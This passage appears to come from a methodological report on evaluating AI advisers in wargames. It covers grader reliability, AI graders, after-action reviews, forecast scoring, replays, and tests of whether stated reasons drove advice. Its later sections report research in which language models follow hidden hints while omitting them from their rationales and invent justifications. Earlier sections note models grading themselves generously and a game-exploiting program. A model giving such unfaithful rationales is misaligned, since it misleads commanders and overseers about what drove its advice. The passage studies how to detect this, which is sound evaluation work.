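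All four models passed. On a scale where an A+ is 4.33, Claude averaged 3.98, an A, and the others between 3.28 and 3.38, a B+. Boyce and colleagues calculate that chance would produce differences this large less than one time in a thousand. That calculation treats 58 category grades as independent, although they came from only eight people, each of whom graded the same performance in three categories. An examiner who liked Claude's manner may well have raised all three grades together, so the pilot contains far fewer than 58 separate judgements. Claude's lead appears in all three panels, which is better evidence than the calculation.

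The questions exposed weaknesses that a prepared answer might have hidden. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement system as current and invented a reference to a curriculum it had never seen. Gemini confused the Army's operating concept with the joint one.

The examiners were also struck by how readily all the models backed down when challenged. When one examiner challenged Claude over a planning error, it answered, "Of course. You're right." This is hard to interpret, because backing down is the right response to a real error. A more informative test would be to challenge a claim that the briefing supports. If the briefing reports that Red has two squadrons, the examiner could ask the blockade adviser whether it is sure there are only two, and see whether it stands by the figure.

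In an oral examination, an adviser's delivery can affect its other marks as well as those for communication. Gemini's voice grew garbled as each session went on, and its answers became repetitive. An examiner who heard both would find it hard to mark them separately. Typed questions avoid this problem. The evaluator should also ask every adviser the same first few questions, so that a harsh examiner doesn't give one of them a harder test.

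### Judging by plausibility

In November 2025 the National Security Institute, a centre at George Mason University, used a much looser method. It had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries, in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia assessed how plausible the AI's behaviour was. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) summarises their comments and reports no numerical ratings.

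The reviewers recognised the AI's mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and military pressure as Russian practice. They also found it too measured, with none of the volatility and brinkmanship they associate with the Kremlin. Matching Russian behaviour is a useful standard for a stand-in for Russia, which ought to make the mistakes Russia would make, but it would be a strange one for an adviser, who ought to avoid them. If graders are asked whether a rationale is "realistic" or "convincing", they may reward an adviser for sounding like a typical staff officer.

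Several of the reviewers' complaints also apply to advisers. The AI's prompt required a rationale of two or three sentences each turn, but the AI mostly described what its move would accomplish and seldom explained why it had chosen that move over another. Wolfe blames the prompt, which didn't require such an explanation, and recommends that the AI record the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. An evaluator whose rubric gives marks for comparing alternatives should check that the adviser's instructions require a comparison, because otherwise the grade partly measures the instructions.

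The game also shows how much a review can depend on the reviewers' expertise. The AI justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that SOLAS doesn't provide for such zones. The AI also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. A panel of generalists could easily have missed both errors. Wolfe adds that the reviewers agreed on some matters and raised widely different concerns on others, but their comments were free-form, so nobody can measure how far they agreed.

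### How many graders

Pass/fail items make agreement measurable. The usual measure is kappa, which allows for the agreement that graders would reach by luck. Suppose that two graders each fail 60 percent of the items. If they did so at random, both would fail an item 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both would pass it 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52 percent of items without having read a word. If they actually agree on 72 percent, they have covered 20 of the 48 points between luck and perfect agreement:

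kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found the same kappa, using a version for more than two graders, when four qualified military planners marked the same 190 item verdicts. Kappa for individual pairs of planners ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, and the planners split two against two on 26 of the verdicts, even though the researchers had made the items as specific as they could. So the score a rationale gets from one expert depends a good deal on who the expert is.

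Broader criteria cause similar trouble. US intelligence agencies judge their reports by Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the government introduced after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) lists the directive's five standards: objectivity, independence from politics, timeliness, use of the available sources, and rules for good analysis called the tradecraft standards. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman) points out that the system assumes people can apply the tradecraft standards consistently.

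Marcoci and colleagues then tested how reliably people can grade reasoning with a rubric drawn from ICD 203. In *Better Together* (2019), 15 raters used the rubric to assess 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable even though the raters had been trained and calibrated, but combined ratings had good to excellent reliability. The researchers recommend at least three raters and expect real problems to be harder than the invented ones.

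Averaging several graders' scores makes the grade more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much. If one grader's scores have reliability r, where 1 is perfect, the average of k graders' scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). When r is 0.4, the average has a reliability of 0.67 with three graders, 0.77 with five and 0.87 with ten. Three graders is a sensible minimum for an adviser's rationale, and five are worth paying for if a decision to buy or field the adviser depends on the grade. Beyond five, the money is usually better spent on grading more turns.

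The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent, and averaging does not reduce an error they share. If all five know that the convoy sank, they will probably all mark the rationale down, and their average will be consistently too low. For the same reason, they should mark alone before discussing anything, as the MilBench examiners did.

### What to hide from the graders

The graders need the rubric, the numbered claims and the briefing as it stood when the adviser gave its advice. They shouldn't see later turns, the final result, or any analysis of what would have happened if Blue had moved differently, since Baron and Hershey found that the outcomes of rejected options influence ratings too. It is also best not to tell them whether the player followed the advice, because a respected commander's decision could sway them. After the graders have judged whether the briefing supported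 each factual claim, the control staff, who know Red's real strength, can separately mark whether the claim was true.

The author's identity is harder to conceal. All eight MilBench examiners knew they were examining AI, and their attitudes to it may have affected the grades. The examiner who used language models only occasionally was pleasantly surprised by them, while frequent users rated them below average. Another examiner gave A-range grades but predicted below-average to failing ones in the survey afterwards. Boyce and colleagues suggest that future examiners read anonymous transcripts.

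An evaluator can also ask a few staff officers to write their own recommendation and rationale for the same turn, and mix these in with the adviser's. This takes each officer perhaps half an hour, while a full mission analysis takes a week or more. Once the clerk has split every rationale into numbered claims, the graders will see less of the prose style that gives an AI away. The officers' scores also supply the human baseline that MA-Bench lacks. A score of 0.43 would be close to the human level if experienced officers average 0.40, but far below it if they average 0.80.

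### When an AI model can do the grading

An AI grader is cheap, and researchers can hide the result from it by leaving the result out of its prompt. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested candidate graders against verdicts that their four planners had already given. To pass, an AI needed a kappa of at least 0.43 with the planners' majority verdict, which was the planners' average kappa with one another. It also needed an F1 score of at least 0.80, which is possible only if the AI catches most of the failures that the planners found and raises few false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 passed with a kappa of 0.54 and an F1 score of 0.82, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 failed.

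The kappa requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because a majority verdict is steadier than one planner's opinion and so easier to agree with, and because the test left out the 26 verdicts on which the planners were evenly split. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by removing each planner in turn and measuring agreement with the majority of the other three. The planners averaged 0.52 and GPT-5.6 averaged 0.46, so by this measure the AI was slightly worse than a typical planner, but better than the weakest of the four.

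It was least reliable on the most serious wrong moves, where its kappa with the experts was only 0.21. That figure comes from 22 verdicts, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to confusing wording, since a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. Asking directly whether the brief makes the mistake would be better. Even with clearer wording, people should grade these items, because each one can lower an adviser's score as much as a critical omission.

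*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an expert's rubric helps an AI grader. It tests tactical and legal judgement using 136 anonymised episodes from wars since 1945. Three experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists. The rule of proportionality, for example, became a comparison of expected military advantage with expected harm to civilians. On 27 test cases, five AI models matched the human experts' verdicts 88.9 percent of the time with the checklists and 71.1 percent without them. They also wrongly condemned 6.2 percent of the lawful decisions with the checklists, compared with 20 percent when they relied on their own legal judgement. The test was small, so the gain in accuracy amounts to only about five verdicts per model, but all five improved.

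The three AI graders in Li and colleagues' main test were also among the nine models being tested. Letting models grade their own work is a known risk. When asked to grade its own performance during MilBench, Gemini gave itself A, A and A−, while the faculty gave it B, B and B+. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that models preferred their own output to better human work.

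MA-Bench seems to conflict with this. Three AI graders from different companies marked the same briefs, and none favoured its own company's models by more than 0.03 points. This is probably because the graders had narrow questions with the answers supplied, which left less room for their own preferences than an open comparison does. It is probably also because MA-Bench contains no human-written briefs, so a general preference for AI writing over human writing would not have shown up.

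An AI grader is acceptable for specific items that come with the correct answer, once it has passed an admission test on a sample from the evaluator's own exercise. The sample should include some of the officers' rationales, marked by at least three experts, to show whether the AI grades human and machine work by the same standard. The grader should come from a different company than the adviser. The evaluator needs to repeat the test whenever the grading model or its prompt changes, and whenever someone has trained the adviser on that grader's scores, because the adviser may have learned to produce what the grader scores highly.

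## Checking the causal claims in the after-action review

Once the graders have locked their marks, the evaluator can bring in the result of the game. Play will have settled some of the adviser's claims, such as whether Red would counter-attack. Others need more work. One game can't show whether doubling the escort changed the result, because Blue sailed with only one size of escort. The natural place to start is the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training.

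### How the Army runs a review

In the after-action review described in the U.S. Army's *FM 7-0 Training* (2021), participants go over what was supposed to happen, establish what did happen, decide what was right or wrong about it, and work out how to do the task better next time. A facilitator asks open-ended questions so that soldiers find their own mistakes instead of being told them. The Army also wants the opposing force to take part, which is particularly useful in a wargame because only the red team knows why Red held back on turn 8. Red's commander and the adviser should both record their reasons during play.

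A review can be simple. In an example from the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post goes over the fight using pinecones to represent its members. Formal reviews take more preparation, and the Army allows about two hours for a battalion. Observers record the time, place and names for whatever they see so the facilitator can merge their notes into one sequence of events.

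After-action reviews work well for people. Keiser and Arthur pooled 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations. The gain was 0.67 standard deviations, or roughly 25 percent, across an earlier set of 46 samples with 2,136 people. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child-welfare agencies of Keiser and Arthur's findings, adds that reviews are particularly effective when participants have an objective record, such as a video, rather than memory alone.

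These gains came from people who could remember the discussion and act differently afterwards. A language model usually keeps nothing from a review unless somebody changes its instructions or training, so the figures don't show how much an AI adviser would improve. An evaluator can still use the Army's questions and rely on records as the Army does. Army guidelines give about half of the review to what to do next time, but an evaluator needs most of it for what happened and why.

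Judging the adviser during the players' own review is also unwise. The Army warns leaders against turning a review into a critique, because people then stop speaking openly, and a commander who followed bad advice may already be reluctant to discuss it. It is better to hold the ordinary review first, then have the clerk, the control staff and the two commanders go through the adviser's numbered claims in a smaller meeting.

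### Reviewing an AI agent

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) at Oregon State University adapted the Army's method, in which a unit reviews itself as a team, so that one person can review an AI and decide when to rely on it. Their paper, *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, sets out seven steps. A facilitator explains the rules of the situation and then the agent's objective. For each decision, an assessor predicts what should happen, describes what did happen, explains why, and decides what the agent ought to change. After the last decision, the assessor draws general lessons about the agent.

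Dodge and colleagues tried the steps on an agent that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two sides buy troops and send them to destroy each other's bases. The agent chose its purchases with a search tree. For each promising purchase, it predicted the enemy's reply, the position that would follow, and its chance of winning from there. Assessors could see part of this tree.

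A first study with 11 students helped to refine the method. In a second study, 22 students used it, some with the full tree and some with a version that showed only the possible purchases and their estimated values. Students with the full tree made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, and the others made 20. Those with the full tree could also spot the agent's false predictions, as when one student noticed that it had been wrong about how many marines would appear.

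Everyone in both studies used the seven steps, so the studies couldn't show whether the steps helped. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) compared people who used AAR/AI with people who didn't. The 65 participants, who had played similar games but had never taken a class on AI, were assigned by coin flip. Everyone saw the same explanations, which contained ten known errors. In one, the agent predicted two units from a building that can produce only one per round.

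The 33 people who used AAR/AI found 23 percent of the errors on average, and the 32 who didn't found 8 percent. The AAR/AI group's reports were also more accurate. About 18 percent of them matched a known error, compared with 12 percent of the other group's. Khanna and colleagues describe the AAR/AI group as almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which makes a gap look larger than a ratio of percentages does. The average share of errors found was about three times as high in the AAR/AI group.

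Some of this gain may be due to extra effort, because people in the AAR/AI group spent longer on the task and had to finish each part of the explanation before moving on. They still missed about three-quarters of the errors in the two decisions they examined, so an evaluator who relies on a review meeting to find an adviser's mistakes should expect it to miss many of them.

A language model is harder to review than the StarCraft agent. That agent used its search tree to choose its purchases, so an error in the tree was an error in its reasoning, whereas a mistake in a language model's written rationale may have had no effect on the recommendation. The tree also contained definite predictions and the alternatives the agent had considered. A language model's rationale may leave these out unless someone asks for them, as the clerk did in the blockade game.

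Readers can also read more into an explanation than it contains. Some of Dodge and colleagues' students were certain they could see the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two steps ahead. Fluent prose probably makes this mistake easier to make. The reviewers should keep to the claims as the clerk recorded them, and not fill in a strategy they assume the adviser had in mind.

### Matching the check to the claim

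The blockade adviser's five claims need different checks. The reviewers should also ask whether each claim holds in the real world or only in the game.

| Claim | Check | What could make it true only in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red has two squadrons left. | Compare it with the control staff's record. | The briefing gives an exact count, which real intelligence seldom can. |
| 2. Red will not counter-attack (80 percent likely). | Score the probability against what Red did. | Red's players are more cautious than a real enemy would be. |
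| 3. Doubling the escort gets the convoy through. | Replay the turn with a different escort. | The combat table overrates large escorts. |
| 4. Blue will not need the reserve later. | Extend the game. | Play stops at turn 8. |
| 5. The allies will accept the risk. | Ask experts. | The person playing the allies wants to keep the game moving. |

Claim 1 is the easiest to check, provided that the record shows the position when the adviser gave its advice, because Red may have lost a squadron since then. If Red had three squadrons at that time, the claim is false even though the briefing supported it.

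Claim 5 is a judgement about how real allied governments would behave. A member of the control staff plays the allies, and that person's ruling decides what happens to Blue, but it is only one opinion. The evaluator can ask at least three people who know those governments to estimate the chance of consent, separately and without hearing the ruling. If their estimates run from 20 to 90 percent, the claim remains unsettled, and the adviser was wrong to state it as a certainty.

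### Scoring the forecasts

A forecast of 80 percent isn't simply right or wrong. The Brier rule, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, gives it a penalty that depends on how far the probability was from what happened:

penalty = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Claim 2 gave an 80 percent chance that Red would hold back. If Red held back, the penalty is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If Red counter-attacked, it is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. A 50 percent forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 either way.

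Because the errors are squared, an adviser gets the lowest average penalty by stating its real estimate. Suppose the adviser's own estimate is 60 percent, but it writes 80 to sound decisive. If 60 percent is correct, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 0.28. Had it written 60, the average would have been 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24, which is lower than for any other number.

One forecast shows very little, so the evaluator needs the average over many. An adviser that makes 20 forecasts at 80 percent and gets 16 right has an average penalty of 0.16. If it gets only 10 right, the average is 0.34, which is worse than always saying 50 percent. But luck still matters with 20 forecasts. An adviser whose 80 percent forecasts come true 80 percent of the time will get 13 or fewer right in about 9 percent of such sets, and so score no better than if it had always said 50 percent.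 This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, but forecasts from one game often aren't, because a single surprise attack can spoil several of them.

The average penalty also depends on how predictable the game was. If Red counter-attacks on one turn in ten, someone who writes "90 percent no attack" every turn without looking at the map will average 0.09. An adviser that averages 0.16 in the same game has added nothing. The evaluator should therefore calculate the penalty for a simple rule like this and report it beside the adviser's.

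The reviewers should leave a forecast out of the average if the game never tested it. For example, if the adviser wrote that Red would attack the port if Blue left it undefended, and Blue then defended it, they can't score the forecast from that game. They can learn more about an important forecast by giving Red's turn 8 briefing to several officers who weren't in the game and asking for their orders. If four out of six order a counter-attack, the adviser's 80 percent forecast that Red would hold back looks poor, even if the original Red commander did hold back.

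### Replaying the game with one factor changed

To test claim 3, that doubling the escort gets the convoy through, the control staff play at least two versions of turn 8. They restore the saved position and play the turn with twelve escorts and then with six, changing nothing else. They repeat both versions many times with new dice rolls and compare how often the convoy arrives.

Smaller differences take more replays to detect. The adviser put the convoy's chances at 85 percent with twelve escorts and 80 percent with six. The staff would need about 900 replays of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the true figures were 85 and 50 percent, about 25 of each would be enough. A computer can run 900 battles overnight, but a panel of umpires can't. Using the same dice rolls in both versions reduces the number needed,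 because a lucky torpedo hit then affects both.

A version with nine escorts is worth adding, since the adviser never ruled out sending only half the reserve. Suppose the convoy arrives in 79 percent of the replays with six escorts, 85 percent with nine and 86 percent with twelve. The adviser was right that more escorts help, but the last three ships add only one percentage point, so its claim is a poor reason for sending them.

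The staff also have to decide whether Red may react to the number of escorts. If Red's orders stay the same in every version, the replays show what the extra escorts do in battle. But a Red commander who would attack a convoy with six escorts might be deterred by twelve. To capture that effect, someone has to play Red afresh in each replay. If the adviser's reason could refer to either effect, the evaluator should run both kinds of replay.

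AI players suit repeated play better than people because they don't remember the last attempt and can play hundreds of games in hours. In September 2026, League and Dawson described a short series of such games in War on the Rocks. AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

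Suppose an adviser to Blue had warned that Red would escalate because of its new weapons. In the second version, Red had the weapons and didn't escalate, which counts against that reason. A warning about Red's objective would have fared better. Reruns can therefore expose a reason that sounds convincing but cites something that makes no difference to the outcome.

League and Dawson suggest that the objectives in a game cause AI players to escalate, whereas Panda and Reddie attribute escalation to the text the models learned from. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of three versions can't settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's players had set goals and chose their moves from a menu, while League and Dawson's began without set goals and wrote their moves freely. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

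A few runs are weak evidence that the objective caused the escalation. For example, an evaluator might find that none of three runs without the objective escalates, while all three runs with it do. If the objective made no difference and three of the six runs were going to escalate anyway, all three would fall in the second group by chance one time in 20. That result is suggestive, but an evaluator who tries several changes and reports the most striking one will see such a pattern more often.

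Separating the effects of the two differences from Payne's game would take four versions, combining set goals or no set goals with a menu or free moves. The evaluator would also need to run all four with several models, because both explanations could be partly right. An objective might lead to escalation only in models that already tend to escalate. Running the same model a thousand times can't reveal this, since every copy has the same biases.

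### Reasons that are true only of the rules

In the blockade game, claim 4 came true because the game ended after turn 8, so Blue had no later need for the reserve. If the adviser had told the clerk that "later" meant the rest of the campaign, the control staff would have to extend the game to test the claim.

It is better to replay from the start of turn 8 with fresh teams, tell them that play will continue past that turn, and keep the new last turn secret. Playing on from the final position would be unfair to both original teams, which may have used up everything on turn 8 because they thought it was the last turn. In half of the replays, Blue sends the whole reserve with the convoy, and in the other half it keeps the reserve in port.

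Suppose the staff play 20 games of each kind up to turn 12. When Blue sends the reserve, Red attacks the port in 14 games and captures it in 11. When Blue keeps the reserve, Red attacks the port in 5 games and captures it in 2. The claim is true up to turn 8 and badly wrong afterwards. The adviser's move may still have been the best way to win the exercise, but a real commander who followed it would probably have lost the port within days.

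The designers may deserve some of the blame. If they told the adviser only to keep the island supplied until turn 8, it did what they asked. Payne's models played very differently when there was a deadline. The reviewers should still mark the claim as true only in the game, or the staff may conclude from a successful exercise that they can safely spend their reserves. Giving the adviser the longer game and asking for new advice is a separate test of what drives its recommendations.

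Some artefacts of a game are harder to spot than a fixed ending. League and Dawson point out that games, unlike real crises, give players a strong bias towards action. A forecast that Red will do something dramatic this turn is therefore more likely to come true in an exercise than in a real crisis. For each claim, the reviewers can ask which feature of the game made it true and whether the real world has anything similar. If they aren't sure, they can change that feature and replay the game.

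A computer program called Eurisko gave advice of this kind in the early 1980s. Its author, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used it to prepare for a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each entrant designed a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget and fought the other fleets under long, complicated rules. Eurisko tried out designs in thousands of simulated battles, and Lenat regularly reviewed the results and threw out the bad ideas. He won the 1981 tournament with 96 ships, most of them small and slow but carrying many weapons, while most entrants brought about 20 large ships.

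The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a fleet's agility became more important. Eurisko found that a fleet could stay agile by destroying its own damaged ships. Lenat won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournament if Lenat entered and won a third time, and he stopped competing.

A rationale for the 1982 tactic might have read, "Destroy the crippled ships, because the rest of the fleet will be more agile." This was true in the tournament, and any number of replays under the same rules would have confirmed it. But the tournament ignored the crews aboard those ships and the ships' usefulness after repairs, which would both matter to a real admiral. Human experts with no stake in the game would have seen this problem at once. They would have found it much harder to spot a slightly generous number in a combat table.

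### Choosing which claims to replay

A large exercise produces far more claims than anyone can test by replaying the game. Global 21, which the US Naval War College held in 2026, had over 700 participants and ran 20 hours a day for nine days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, who describe the game's lessons, tried using AI to find the important moments. Analysts loaded game data into MAGE, a system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, and it helped identify key findings during play. They kept MAGE's findings separate from the human analysts' findings and then compared the two.

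Compton and colleagues report that the tools can struggle to work out how much an individual player's decision mattered, which is the most important question here. The tools can also struggle to combine information from different sources and to tell important developments from minor events in a complex battle. They are improving, but Compton and colleagues don't yet consider them good enough for data as complicated as a wargame's. An AI summary of "the decisions that won the game" is therefore a weak basis for deciding which of an adviser's claims to test.

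In Global 21, analysts had to separate the decisions of commanders and their staffs from those of watch officers. The game's detailed simulations needed an exact course, speed and salvo size for ships, but the commanders were making much broader choices. A few players therefore served as watch officers and filled in the details during adjudication, within the limits of the commanders' orders. In the blockade game, if a watch officer had sent the convoy around a storm and into Red's submarines, the loss would be little evidence for or against the adviser's reasons for a larger escort.

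Replays can show which decisions mattered. The control staff start from the position before a decision, play it on many times with the adviser's move and many times with the next best move, and compare how often Blue wins. If Blue wins 60 percent of the games with one move and 58 percent with the other, there is little point in reviewing that turn at length. A difference of 30 points makes the adviser's reasons worth examining closely. This works only if the players or software in the replays are reasonably competent, because a clumsy Blue team can waste a good move.

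The evaluator should choose at least some of the claims before learning the result. Reviewers who look only at turns that went badly will find plenty of false claims, but they won't know whether the successful turns had just as many. A sensible rule is to test every claim that a major recommendation depends on, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample gives a fair estimate of how often the adviser's claims are false.

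### When every replay agrees

A replay tests a claim against the game's model of the world, and the model may be wrong. Suppose the game's software, like the adviser's data in the convoy example, gives Red's submarines a range of 400 miles instead of 4,000. Every replay will then support the false claim that they can't reach the northern strait. After a thousand replays, the staff will be very confident in that claim, and a real convoy could be sunk if they rely on it.

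League and Dawson make the same point about AI players with the example of a butcher whose thumb is on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise answer that is still wrong, and the only way to detect the error is to compare the scale with something else. Adding detail to the simulation doesn't remove the problem, because each detail is another assumption that somebody has to check.

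The evaluator can start checking the most important claims by varying the doubtful numbers. If the convoy gets through whether the submarines' range is 400 miles or 4,000, the exact figure hardly matters. If it gets through only when the range is below 600 miles, someone needs to find out the real range before relying on the advice. A second simulation by a different developer can also help, although both developers may have copied a figure from the same handbook. Records of real operations and trials at sea are better evidence, but none exist for many claims about a future war.

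The review should therefore record two verdicts for each claim: whether it holds in the game and whether it holds in the real world. The second will often be "unknown". For claim 3, the reviewer might record that extra escorts helped in 900 replays under the current combat table, but that nobody has compared the table with real convoy losses. An officer reading the file later can then see that the replays are evidence about the table, and that the advice about real convoys still needs a test.

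## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the advice

The grading and the after-action review both test whether the adviser's stated reasons are sound. An adviser can do well on both and still have recommended the move for another reason, such as a remark by the commander.

High scores for soundness do not reliably indicate faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared the faithfulness of models' reasoning with the correctness of their answers and found no consistent link across models and datasets. However, unfaithfulness in the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. It is therefore sensible to start testing with decisions where the model is uncertain what to advise.

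### Influences that the rationale leaves out

To catch a model leaving an influence out of its stated reasons, a researcher needs to control that influence. Turpin and colleagues (2023) ordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on a new question even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

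*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and a later one in which Chen and colleagues (2025) put a hint such as "the answer is C" into the prompt. The models usually chose the hinted answer, often when they would have chosen a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

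A commander's remark that the northern route looks best is a hint of the same kind. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints included a professor's opinion and an answer key obtained without permission. Young ran the models 41,832 times on 498 exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7 percent of the time for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with the other models in between.

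Those figures come from the models' full reasoning, which a commander may never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, searching the reasoning trace and the final answer separately for telltale words such as "professor". The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4 percent of cases, in both places in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best record when Young judged the full reasoning, mentioned the hint only in its trace in 92.5 percent of its cases.

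The 55.4 percent figure probably overstates the problem for an adviser that has to write a rationale, because many of these final answers were a single letter with no reasons. Invented reasons were rarer but more worrying. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 gave medical reasons for one option in its trace. In its answer, it followed the hint to a different option and defended that choice with a theory about dilute urine that appears nowhere in the trace. A grader who saw only the answer would have had no reason to be suspicious. The evaluator should obtain the trace wherever the supplier allows it, and list any factors that appear there but not in the rationale.

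Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is hard because a trace can mention a hint without attributing the answer to it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the word search found a mention in the trace or the answer in almost 98 percent of cases, but an AI judge that read the reasoning found that the models acknowledged the influence in only 54 percent. Young reports that agreement between automated classifiers on hints of this type fell as low as a kappa of 0.06, which is barely better than chance. A commander's preference is the same type of hint, so people should check these cases themselves.

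Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no paragraph can list everything that influenced an answer. They had three small models answer the same hinted questions many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 percent for the other two. When the hint was in the prompt's formatting or metadata, extra attempts did little to raise the chance of a mention.

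This is a fair warning against treating every omission as a deception. But a commander reads only one rationale, and it will usually omit an influence that appears once in 16 attempts. The evaluator can apply the method by running the saved prompt 16 times and listing every factor that any of the rationales mentions. Factors that appear only once or twice are good candidates for further testing.

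### Choices settled before the reasoning

A model's answer may also be fixed before it writes any reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for this in five small models. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, just before it began to reason about a yes-or-no question. They then built a probe, a simple formula for predicting the model's answer from those numbers.

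The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On three of the tasks (spotting anachronisms, judging social behaviour, and judging whether statements about sport were plausible), the probe scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. On logic puzzles it scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

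Even if an answer can be read early from a model's internal activity, honest reasoning might have reached the same answer. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed that activity towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. The answer often flipped, and some models made up facts to support it, in one case claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Because the push continued throughout the reasoning, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the early choice, but it does show that these models will readily justify an answer imposed from outside.

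Written reasoning improved accuracy most on the logic puzzles, where it raised Gemma 2 9B from 65 to 90 percent. The model was presumably using the text to work out the answers. An adviser probably does the same when it calculates whether a convoy has enough fuel for a detour. But judging whether Red will back down may be more like answering the questions about social behaviour, where the probe could predict almost every answer in advance.

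Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to detect the influence of hints. They asked three small open-weight models the same questions with and without a hint, and called the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer. They kept only the responses whose reasoning never mentioned the hint. A probe applied before the model started writing detected motivated reasoning about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did from the full text, and a probe applied at the end did better. A stronger model reading the text might narrow that gap, though reasoning that never mentions the hint contains little evidence of its influence.

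Probes require access to the model's internals and a large set of labelled examples. A staff that rents a commercial adviser won't have these, though the supplier may be able to run the probes. But anyone with the saved prompt can change a fact in it and ask the adviser again.

### Asking again with one fact changed

Besides replaying a turn to check whether a claim is true, the evaluator can ask the adviser again to test whether the claim influenced its advice. The evaluator changes one fact in the saved prompt and runs it in a fresh session, so that the adviser can't see its earlier answer and defend it. If the recommendation changes, the fact influenced it. A faithful rationale cites the most influential facts and doesn't rely on facts that have no influence.

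In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. Its explanations often cited the applicants' traits, skills and ages, but never their gender. When Matton and colleagues swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. Each explanation was reasonable, so nobody could have spotted the problem by reading just one.

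A full test uses a second model to list the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and rewrite the question with one concept changed at a time. It then estimates how far each change shifts the answers and how often the explanations cite that concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two estimates. It is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that shift the answers most, and negative when they mostly cite the ones that shift them least. On medical questions, the method found misleading explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet of which evidence had influenced their answers.

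In the blockade game, the obvious fact to change is that play stops after turn 8. The prompt includes this fact, but the adviser's rationale is based on Red's weakness and never mentions the last turn. The deadline may still have influenced the advice, since GPT-5.2 played very differently in Payne's games when there was a deadline. Suppose the prompt also contains a remark by Blue's commander in favour of a strong escort, and the evaluator runs the original prompt and four altered ones 20 times each.

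| Change to the prompt | Runs that recommend sending the whole reserve | Rationales that cite this factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | – |
| Red has four squadrons instead of two | 16 of 20 | 100 percent |
| The allies have refused to accept the risk | 17 of 20 | 75 percent |
| Blue's commander prefers to hold ships back | 12 of 20 | 0 percent |
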